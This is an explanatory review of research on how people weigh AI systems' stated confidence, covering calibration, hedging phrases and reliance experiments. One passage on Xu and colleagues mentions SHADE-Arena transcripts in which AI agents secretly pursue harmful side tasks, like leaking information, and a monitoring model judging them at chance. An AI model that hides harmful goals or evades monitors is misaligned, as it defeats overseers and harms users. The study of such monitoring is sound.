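# How people weigh an AI system's stated confidence when deciding whether to rely on it

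## What it means to rely on a system's stated confidence

AI systems often tell users how confident they are. A chatbot may begin an answer with "I'm not sure, but", print "90% confident" beside a figure, or say before starting a task that it expects to do well. Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and machine learning study whether people who see such statements follow the answer, check it or discard it, and how often that is the right choice.

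A person might ask a search engine built on a large language model a yes-or-no medical question that is too hard to answer from memory, and get back a paragraph, with links, that begins "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". They can submit the answer as it stands, open the links, search elsewhere, or go with their own hunch. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, put 404 participants in roughly this position, with eight such questions each. Most of the system's answers were adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong.

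### Reliance, trust and delegation

Expressed confidence is anything a system says or shows about how likely it is to be right. A hedge is a phrase that weakens a claim. A confidence score is a number or fixed label, such as "80%" or "high". A self-assessment is a system's prediction, before it acts, of how well it will do a task. The principal is the person who decides whether to rely on the system and bears the result.

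Reliance is acting on a system's output or letting the system act, whereas trust is an attitude. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) uses Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between accepting vulnerability and acting on advice. People short of time use tools they partly distrust, and people who rate a tool highly still overrule it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), questionnaire scores for trust and willingness to rely correlated with actually following the AI's advice at r = 0.425, which leaves about 82% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. A finding that some wording lowered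 trust therefore doesn't establish whether people relied on the system less.

Overreliance is following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) extends overreliance to cases where someone hands a decision to a system that should not have been given it. The extension matters because people can rely on a system at two points. In adoption, they accept or reject an answer after seeing it, while in delegation, they let the system act before anyone has seen its output.

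*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a "blind" user who commits to an AI knowing only its average reliability across all tasks, not its reliability on the task at hand. A company policy of using an AI tool by default works this way. People who delegate can still check the work afterwards. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker chooses whether to delegate a task and how thoroughly to verify the result, spends effort on verifying, and redoes the work if the check finds an error. But when people delegate, the AI's stated confidence may be the only information they have about its reliability on that particular task.

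### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of the evidence on adoption comes from one laboratory design, the judge-advisor system. According to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, Sniezek and Buckley introduced it to study how people consult one another. A participant acts as the judge and considers a question. An advisor, usually unseen, supplies an answer, and the judge then gives a final one. In AI studies, the advisor is a model, or text that the experimenters present as a model's output.

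Some experiments show participants the question and the advice together, in one step. Others ask for an unaided answer first, then show the advice and ask again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 collected a separate first answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) favors the two-step design because people who see the advice with the question have less incentive to engage with the problem, which can artificially inflate overreliance. But many real users never form a first answer, and the one-step design may represent them better. Kim and colleagues used one step because they had chosen questions that participants could not be expected to answer alone.

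The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's. It doesn't require participants to answer before seeing the AI's answer, but it counts matches that would have happened anyway as reliance. Kim and colleagues could estimate how common these were from a group that never saw the AI. That group gave the AI's answer 58.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% in the group that saw its answers without any hedge, so only the 22.5-point difference is an effect of access to the system. Agreement is therefore fine for comparing groups but nearly useless for judging whether one person relied on the AI.

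Switching is the share of cases in which a person drops their first answer for the AI's, so it doesn't count coincidental agreement as reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from their own. This definition leaves out all cases of initial agreement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes that nobody can infer reliance when the first answer already matches the advice. Yet a confident statement may have an effect in those cases too, because a person who already leans towards the AI's answer may read it and stop checking.

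Neither measure shows whether the advice was worth following. Studies that account for this separate cases by whether the judge's initial answer and the advice were correct. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures now in common use: how often judges who started out wrong adopt correct advice, and how often judges who started out right reject wrong advice. An older scheme compares only the advice with the final answer. It therefore counts judges as overreliant if they started with a wrong answer, received the same answer as advice and kept it, even though the advice didn't change their answer.

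For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, weight of advice. With a first estimate *A*, a recommendation *R* and a final estimate *B*,

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{B - A}{R - A}$$

A judge who first guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 46 has moved 0.3 of the way towards the advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that this ratio is useful because a final answer close to the model's can come from a large revision or from a first guess that was already close, and only a large revision gives a high weight. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. Judges moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose description suggested low-quality advice, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for high-quality ones. What people hear about an advisor therefore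 affects the weight they give the advice, though here the descriptions came from the experimenters, not the advisor.

Averages of this ratio can mislead. Love and colleagues point out that a mean of 0.3 may come from someone who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or from someone who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and copies it on the rest. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) adds that the ratio can be below zero or above one, and that it is unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate, because the denominator is then tiny.

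All three measures assume one question, one piece of advice and one decision. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that chatbot conversations break this assumption because a user may keep a paragraph's argument but reject its conclusion, or adopt a framing from three turns earlier. They recommend also tracking checking behaviour, such as clicks on sources. Agreement and checking can change independently. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying a model's uncertainty and found that participants agreed more under one display but verified less under another.

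### Calibration and discrimination

How much weight a confidence statement deserves depends on the system that produces it. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of cases in which the system is right: of all the answers given at 70%, 70% should be correct. To measure it, researchers sort *N* answers into *M* bins by stated confidence and average the gaps, which gives the expected calibration error (ECE):

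$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *B<sub>m</sub>* is the set of answers in bin *m*, acc is the share that are right, and conf is their average stated confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the score depends on the choice of bin boundaries.

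Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high confidence is on average. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

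A system can have either property without the other. Each of the four invented systems below answers 100 questions and gets 80 right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% on every right answer, 70% on every wrong one | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 96% on 50 answers (48 right), 64% on the other 50 (32 right) | 0 | 0.75 |
| 95% on every answer | 0.15 | 0.50 |

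The system that states 80% throughout is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answer to check. The one that states 90% and 70% has the worst calibration in the table, yet a principal who knew its habits could catch every error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful figure for deployment because it doesn't measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy. That matters for a reader new to a system. An experienced reader can in principle correct for confidence that runs too high, but no correction would make a constant 80% show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

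Some models state nearly the same confidence for every answer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) found one model whose stated confidence hardly varied on clean images. Its calibration looked good because it was nearly always right, but its AUROC was 0.49. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward for calibrated confidence. Its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve, because the model had shifted its stated confidence among a few high values. When they taught the model to use the whole range of values before applying the reward, both measures improved.

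*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that, on factual questions, the AUROC of models' confidence signals, which measures how well they separate correct answers from incorrect ones, is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, withholding enough low-confidence answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also withheld 52% of the correct ones. People deciding whether to rely on a system seldom have such figures for it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

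### What an ideal user would do

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive a rule for a person who can either accept the AI's answer or solve the problem alone. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the problem takes effort worth λ. The person alone would be right with probability *a*. If the AI is right with probability *c*, accepting is worth *c* − (1 − *c*)β on average, and solving is worth *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ. Accepting is the better choice when

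$$c \ge a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

If answering alone takes no effort, a person should follow whichever is more likely to be right, themselves or the system. Effort lowers how likely the system must be to be right before they should accept its answer, but it lowers this less when mistakes are more harmful. Suppose someone would be right 95% of the time alone, with effort worth a tenth of what a right answer gains. They should accept the system's answer if it is at least 90% likely to be right when a mistake loses as much as a right answer gains, or at least 94% likely when a mistake loses nine times as much.

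Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, models people who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. Leaving aside partly correct answers, the benefit of verifying is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that the person notices, times the chance that they then get the answer right alone. Verifying is worthwhile when this benefit outweighs the effort. A confidence statement can therefore help someone who always consults the AI, by indicating which answers are worth checking.

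Bansal and colleagues assume that the person can read *c* straight off the system's confidence. With an uncalibrated score, or a phrase like "I'm sure", the principal has to work it out by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{"sure"}) = \frac{P(\text{"sure"} \mid \text{right})\,P(\text{right})}{P(\text{"sure"} \mid \text{right})\,P(\text{right}) + P(\text{"sure"} \mid \text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}$$

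Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and says "I'm sure" on 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, it says this on 760 of the 800 right ones and 170 of the 200 wrong ones. So about 82% of its "sure" answers are right, and hearing the phrase raises the estimated chance that an answer is right by only two points. If an equally accurate AI says "I'm sure" on 70% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, the phrase appears on 560 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and the estimate rises to about 93%.

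Whether those points matter depends on the decision. The person with a bar of 90% should solve the problem herself by default, since the AI's 80% accuracy is below her bar. The indiscriminate AI's "I'm sure" doesn't help her, because those answers are right only 82% of the time. The selective AI's "I'm sure" clears her bar on 60% of questions, which raises her average score from 0.80 to 0.84 under the payoffs above. The indiscriminate AI omits the phrase on only 70 answers in 1,000, but the omission is more informative, since just 57% of those answers are right. A person with a bar of 75% would accept answers by default, so the missing phrase is the useful signal for her.

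Even someone who follows the rule perfectly will sometimes follow a wrong answer. Biswas gives the case of an AI that is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%. Accepting its answers is the best choice, yet counting outcomes still gives an average overreliance of 0.15 per question. Guo and colleagues avoid this by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the loss from following it on the wrong questions. A hedge that makes people warier of every answer can reduce only the first loss. To reduce the second, stated confidence has to tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and people have to respond to the difference.

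Evidential use means giving a confidence statement weight in proportion to how well it predicts that the system is right. That is very little weight if the system says "I'm sure" indiscriminately, and a good deal if it says so selectively. Reassurance means feeling safer, or checking less, because a confidence statement is present, whether or not it is informative. Both can raise agreement with the system, so researchers need to compare statements that differ in how well they predict correctness to tell which one people are doing.

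## What is lost between the model's confidence and the reader's estimate

People can use a model's stated confidence as evidence only if it carries information about the model's accuracy. The model has an internal probability that its answer is correct, it expresses its confidence in words or a number, and the reader turns that statement into an estimate. Researchers can measure each of these steps separately. In many of the models they have tested, much of the information in the internal probability is lost when the model states its confidence.

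### Three ways to obtain a model's confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. To measure the model's confidence on a multiple-choice question, researchers take the probabilities of the letters A to D at the place where the answer goes and rescale them to sum to one. If the raw values are 0.42, 0.21, 0.14 and 0.07, which sum to 0.84, the confidence in the leading option is 0.42/0.84, or 0.5. Open questions have no fixed list of options, and averaging the probabilities of the words in the answer mostly measures how fluent the text is. Researchers therefore often show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true" as the confidence.

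Researchers can estimate a model's confidence without access to its internals by asking it the same question several times and taking the share of the most common answer. If seven of ten answers match, the confidence is 0.7. With free text, they first group the answers that mean the same thing. The method multiplies the computation needed for each question, and it gives a wrong answer a confidence of 1 if the model repeats it all ten times.

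The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it, either as a percentage or as an answer worded as confidently as it deserves. This is also closest to what users see, since Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that commercial services usually hide token probabilities. To score hedges numerically, they collected people's ratings of hedged sentences and trained a small model to predict those ratings. A calibration score for a model's hedges therefore includes an estimate of how people read them.

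### How well each method tracks correctness

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared these methods in 23 versions of open models from the Qwen3.5, Aya Expanse, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and EuroLLM families. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement, hedges and, last, stated percentages. When stating percentages, the models favored multiples of five, and some gave less than 25% confidence in an answer chosen from four options, which is below the odds of a random guess. Asking models to write a hedge with their answer also raised the calibration error of the token probabilities from 0.11 to 0.28. On open questions, hedges had a slightly lower error than average token probability (0.49 versus 0.54), but both errors are large enough to make the measures nearly useless as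 probabilities.

Tao and colleagues tested several larger models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, with refusals counted as zero confidence.

| Model | Hedges, plain question | Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
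| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The results from these 2025 models don't support a general preference for words or numbers. For GPT-5, only the percentages were informative, while for Claude Sonnet 4 only the hedges were, and only when it had been told to hedge. A user who has learned to read one model's confidence can't safely read another's the same way. Most people also ask the plain question, which produced the least informative hedges in all five models.

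The same model's confidence can be informative on one kind of question and nearly useless on another. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini answer each question 20 times and report its confidence each time. They combined the reports into one confidence for the majority answer and recalibrated it against known outcomes. On their full benchmark, which includes reading, factual and reasoning questions, this confidence had an AUROC of 0.81 and a calibration error of 0.03. In three safety subsets, the model had to judge from 306 transcripts whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, for example by secretly leaking information or steering a user towards a dubious link. They tried 39 ways of computing confidence on these subsets, and the best had an AUROC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

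Much of the failure came from SHADE-Arena, a collection of transcripts in which some AI agents pursue a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one. GPT-5 mini was right on only 59% of these, but its confidence stayed high. Recalibration can't fix this, because the model's confidence was no higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones. The 0.81 may not describe ordinary questions, because Xu and colleagues give the size of the full benchmark in this analysis as 191 questions, which is also the size of a subset they had picked for the model's low confidence.

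### Commitment and correctness

If a model's stated confidence is only loosely related to whether its answer is right, it may instead reflect something else, such as the model's readiness to stand by that answer. Kumaran (2026) tested this possibility in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told there would be a second step. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the confidence rating predicted that choice with how well it predicted whether the answer was right.

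Four of the eight models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) answered without a reasoning phase. The other four were reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with its reasoning switched on). In the first group, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one test. Across all eight models, the AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for the model's later choice than for correctness, a gap that token probabilities did not show.

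Kumaran considers whether noise alone could explain this gap. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model withheld any answer whose confidence fell below a threshold, the rating would predict the choice very well, because it determines the choice, but would predict correctness less well, because the estimate is noisy. To rule this out, Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything that token probabilities could account for. On that explanation, the remainder would be noise. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the later choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49.

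This test depends on token probabilities being a good measure of the evidence for an answer. They were in the models without reasoning. In reasoning models, the uncertainty is spread over a long chain of text, and stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven cases Kumaran could compare. The argument is therefore weaker for reasoning models, although the gap was just as large. Evidence from inside Gemma 4 supports the main claim. A simple classifier, given the model's internal state just after it had answered, predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94 but correctness with only 0.66.

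"95% confident" from one of these models may better predict whether the model would keep its answer than whether the answer is right. The two are related, since every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, but the difference ranged from 3 to 26 percentage points.

### Whether a model's hedges mean anything to the model

A hedge could still be useful if a model used it in an unusual but consistent way. For example, a model might write "perhaps" whenever it is about 80% sure, and a regular user could learn that. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for this consistency in 13 models: GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, five sizes of Qwen3 and two Llama models. They told the models to hedge when uncertain and collected answers on 11 sets of questions.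 For every sentence, they sampled further answers and took the share that did not contradict it as the model's internal confidence. The confidence that "perhaps" expresses for a given model and task is then the average across all the sentences that contain it.

Within a single task, a model's phrases were a fairly reliable guide to its internal confidence. Predicting GPT-5's confidence in a new sentence from the average for its phrase gave an average error of 0.11. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages from one task to another, the error grew to 0.26. The averages also differed little between phrases. On a given task, their typical spread was only 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the models' confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1.

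The order of the phrases seemed more stable across tasks, but largely because Liu and Cohan counted sentences with no hedge as one of the "phrases". With those sentences included, the ranking on one task correlated with the ranking on another at 0.86 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 in Qwen3-32B. Without them, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27. A regular user of these models could learn that a hedged sentence is less certain than a plain one, but not much about whether "probably" is stronger than "I think".

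Some information is lost when a model puts a probability into words, even if it knows the probability. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated predictions about floods, cancer, gambling and other events, and had them pick one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models were GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3-32B and six smaller open models. They usually picked the same phrase when given the same input again, but they sometimes gave the higher of two probabilities the phrase for a less likely event. This happened even when they were given the probability directly instead of having to estimate it. The paper's score also penalizes a model for leaving some of the seven phrases unused, so "miscalibrated" here covers using too few phrases as well as using them out of order.

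### How people read the phrases

Readers have to judge how much a stated percentage is worth, but with a phrase such as "very likely" they also have to work out what number it stands for. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined results from decades of psychology studies into a table of the numbers people attach to 115 phrases, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. They then computed a matching table for GPT-4o from its answers to science questions, giving each phrase the number that best predicted whether the answers containing it were right.

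| Phrase | People | GPT-4o (fitted) |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| sure | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

People's reading of "sure" matches how GPT-4o uses it. However, people take "very likely" to express much more confidence than "I think", while GPT-4o's "very likely" answers were correct much less often than its "I think" answers. A reader who double-checks the "I think" answers and accepts the "very likely" ones would therefore be checking the more reliable answers.

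The GPT-4o column describes one model's record on one set of questions, not the model's internal probability or how it would interpret the phrase if asked. The values are also doubtful as probabilities, since a zero for "likely" would mean that such answers were never right. To three decimals, all the GPT-4o values that Duan and colleagues print are multiples of 1/31, which looks more like a ranking rescaled to fit between 0 and 1 than like measured accuracy. The order of the phrases is probably more reliable than the values.

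The human column averages estimates from people who disagree. Tao and colleagues say that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably be read as either 30% or 70% confidence. When Terranova and colleagues asked people for a range instead of a single number, English speakers gave ranges about 23 points wide on average. Some people's ranges for the same answer did not overlap.

These ranges cover 80 answers in each of seven languages, with between seven and ten native speakers per language. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the weakest hedges than speakers of the other languages, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the strongest statements. Averaged over all 80 answers, the Italian range ran from 47% to 69% and the Japanese range from 34% to 60%. These differences may come from the phrases as much as from the people, since GPT-5 mini wrote the hedged answers separately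 in each language, and a "low confidence" phrase in Italian may express more confidence than its Japanese counterpart. Either way, a model asked for the same level of doubt in both languages leaves an Italian reader more confident than a Japanese one.

The models' own confidence was also less reliable outside English. Averaged over all the methods, the models were better calibrated in English than in German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese or Hindi, while the difference from French was too small to be sure of. The models were also less accurate in the other languages, but Terranova and colleagues found that language still made a difference to calibration after they accounted for accuracy.

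### What readers make of a whole answer

In ordinary use, a hedge comes with an answer and usually with reasons, and the reader has to judge them together. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how confidence carries over from the model's internal probability to the reader's estimate, using three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini).

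GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that ranges from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from token probabilities, using the procedures described above for multiple-choice and open questions. For each model they picked around 350 questions so that this confidence was spread roughly evenly from low to high. This made the sets harder than usual. GPT-3.5 answered 55% correctly, PaLM 2 50% and GPT-4o mini 63%, compared with 85% for GPT-4o mini on the larger sample that its questions came from.

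The 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, each saw 40 questions answered by one model. For each question, they read the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did not see the model's internal confidence. Participants with multiple-choice questions then gave their own answer.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The calibration gap is the error of people's estimates minus the error of the model's internal confidence, and the discrimination gap is the same comparison for AUROC. The last column of each table comes from a second experiment with another 179 people.

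| Calibration error | Model, internal | People, default explanation | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

| AUROC | Model, internal | People, default explanation | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

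People reading the default explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' token probabilities separated them fairly well. This discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models. The calibration gap was large for the two models that answered multiple-choice questions, at 0.16 and 0.14, and people mostly overestimated how accurate those answers were. For GPT-4o mini, the calibration gap was only 0.02. People who rated their own expertise in a topic above 50% did not appear to be any better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it.

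Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which they tested, why the explanations sound more confident than the model is. Training on human preferences may reward detailed and convincing explanations, and once a model has committed to an answer, it may produce whatever text best supports it.

In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their internal confidence. For all three models, readers' estimates rose clearly with each step up in stated confidence. To see what would have happened if the wording had followed the internal confidence, the researchers then kept only the estimates where the two happened to match, for instance where GPT-3.5 had written "sure" and its internal confidence was above 0.75. For these estimates, shown in the matched column, readers' AUROC was 0.05 to 0.10 higher,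 which closed between a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap.

No reader used a system with matched wording, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best result on the same data. The gain doesn't depend entirely on that choice, since the AUROC for GPT-3.5 averaged 0.65 over all the cut-offs they tried, against 0.59 with default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results after the same filtering.

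Better estimates did not lead to better answers. People gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they gave a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They had learned something about when to doubt the model, but they didn't know enough to do better by themselves, and they had no other source to consult in the study.

The second experiment also varied the length of the explanations. Depending on the model, the median was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Readers were more confident with short explanations than with none, and most confident with long ones, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical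 test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

The extra text reassured people without giving them any information about whether the answer was right. Length can therefore weaken the effect of a hedge at the top of an answer. If a system writes "I'm somewhat sure" and then gives a hundred words of reasons, its reader will be more confident than if it had stopped after the first sentence.

### "Very likely", from model to reader

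None of these studies measured all three steps for the same phrase, so this example starts from an invented number. Suppose GPT-4o's internal probability for an answer to a science question is 0.60, and it writes that the answer is "very likely" correct. On the scale that Duan and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's record, "very likely" scores 0.36, about half as high as "I think". A reader who interprets the phrase as people usually do will estimate the chance at about 0.85. If she accepts only answers that are at least 75% likely to be right and works out the rest herself, she will accept this one, although the model's own probability was 15 points below her threshold.

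## What hedging words do to agreement and accuracy

A person can read "I'm not sure, but" as a sign that an answer is unreliable and still submit it. The most informative experiment on how people respond to hedges is an early one by Kim and colleagues, who gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. They collected the AI's answers in July 2023 and ran the experiment that September, after registering their hypotheses and analysis plan.

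The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One saw the AI's answers with no hedges. A second saw hedges in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me"), and a third saw impersonal ones ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). The fourth had no AI and didn't know the study involved one. All four groups could search the web. In the two hedging groups, only half of the answers carried a hedge, chosen at random, so a hedge was no more likely to appear on a wrong answer than on a right one.

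| | No hedge | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answers that are correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

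First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9, both statistically significant changes. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by amounts that could be due to chance.

The people without the AI were the most accurate and the fastest. The AI answered only half the questions correctly, fewer than most people did with a search engine. In the group without the AI, 93% said they had based their answers on a web search, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged AI answers. First-person hedges raised accuracy to roughly the level of the group without the AI, but people took half a minute longer per question than that group.

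### Where the extra correct answers came from

Random hedges can't tell anyone which answers are wrong, so the rise in accuracy needs an explanation. The first step is to find out which answers people stopped agreeing with. Let *r* be the share of the AI's right answers that people agree with, and *w* the share of its wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who disagrees with a wrong answer is correct. With an AI that is right half the time,

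$$\text{agreement} = \frac{r + w}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{r + (1 - w)}{2}$$

and therefore

$$w = \text{agreement} - \text{accuracy} + 0.5, \qquad r = \text{agreement} + \text{accuracy} - 0.5$$

Without hedges, *w* is 67%. With first-person hedges, *w* falls to 52% and *r* rises from 95% to 98%. These figures are approximate because the published percentages are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and between questions. Such estimates don't average the way raw percentages do.

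In an exploratory analysis they had not preregistered, Kim and colleagues also looked at right and wrong answers separately. The table converts their accuracy figures into rates of agreement with the AI.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (coincidental matches) | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
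| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

When the AI hedged in the first person, people agreed with its wrong answers 52% of the time, averaged across two sets of results. This was 15 points lower than without hedges. They agreed with its right answers about 91% of the time, compared with 88.5% without hedges. An earlier derived figure of 95% for right answers without hedges was too high, but the conclusion that hedging hardly changes agreement with right answers still holds.

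Hedges probably improved accuracy by prompting people to check the AI's answers. If people had only reversed the AI's answer now and then, they would have given up right answers as often as wrong ones, and accuracy would not have changed, so they must have got information from somewhere else. In the first-person group, people said they had used a web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. They also based fewer of their final answers on what the AI had told them when it hedged (57% against 73%). Of the 186 people in the hedging groups, 13 wrote that the AI's uncertainty had led them to use a search engine.

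Extra searching probably doesn't explain the whole effect. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 44% to 52% on questions the AI got wrong. People without the AI, nearly all of whom searched, got 65% of the same questions right. If the extra 11% who searched improved from 44% to 65%, that would account for only about 2 of the roughly 8 points gained. Others may have read the answer more skeptically or looked harder at its sources, although recorded clicks on links did not rise. The searches are also self-reported. Searching rose for hedged answers compared with unhedged ones in the same group, but the differences between groups were not significant.

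### "I'm not sure" and "it's unclear"

This experiment is usually summarized as showing that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones, and the exploratory figures suggest that the advantage came mainly from wrong answers without a hedge. On wrong answers that carried a hedge, the two wordings did about equally well, leaving agreement at 48% and 52%. On wrong answers without one, people who saw first-person hedges agreed 56% of the time, compared with 67% both for people who saw impersonal hedges and for people who saw no hedges at all. The first-person wording seems to have made people warier of the system in general, while the impersonal wording seems to have made them warier only of the particular answer it appeared in.

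The reasons participants gave for the hedges fit this. About 21% of the first-person group attributed them to limitations of the AI itself, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often cited conflicting sources or a hard question (52% against 41%). Willingness to use the system fell only in the first-person group, though ratings of its competence, benevolence and integrity hardly changed in either group. One participant in the first-person group called the AI "very non-committal".

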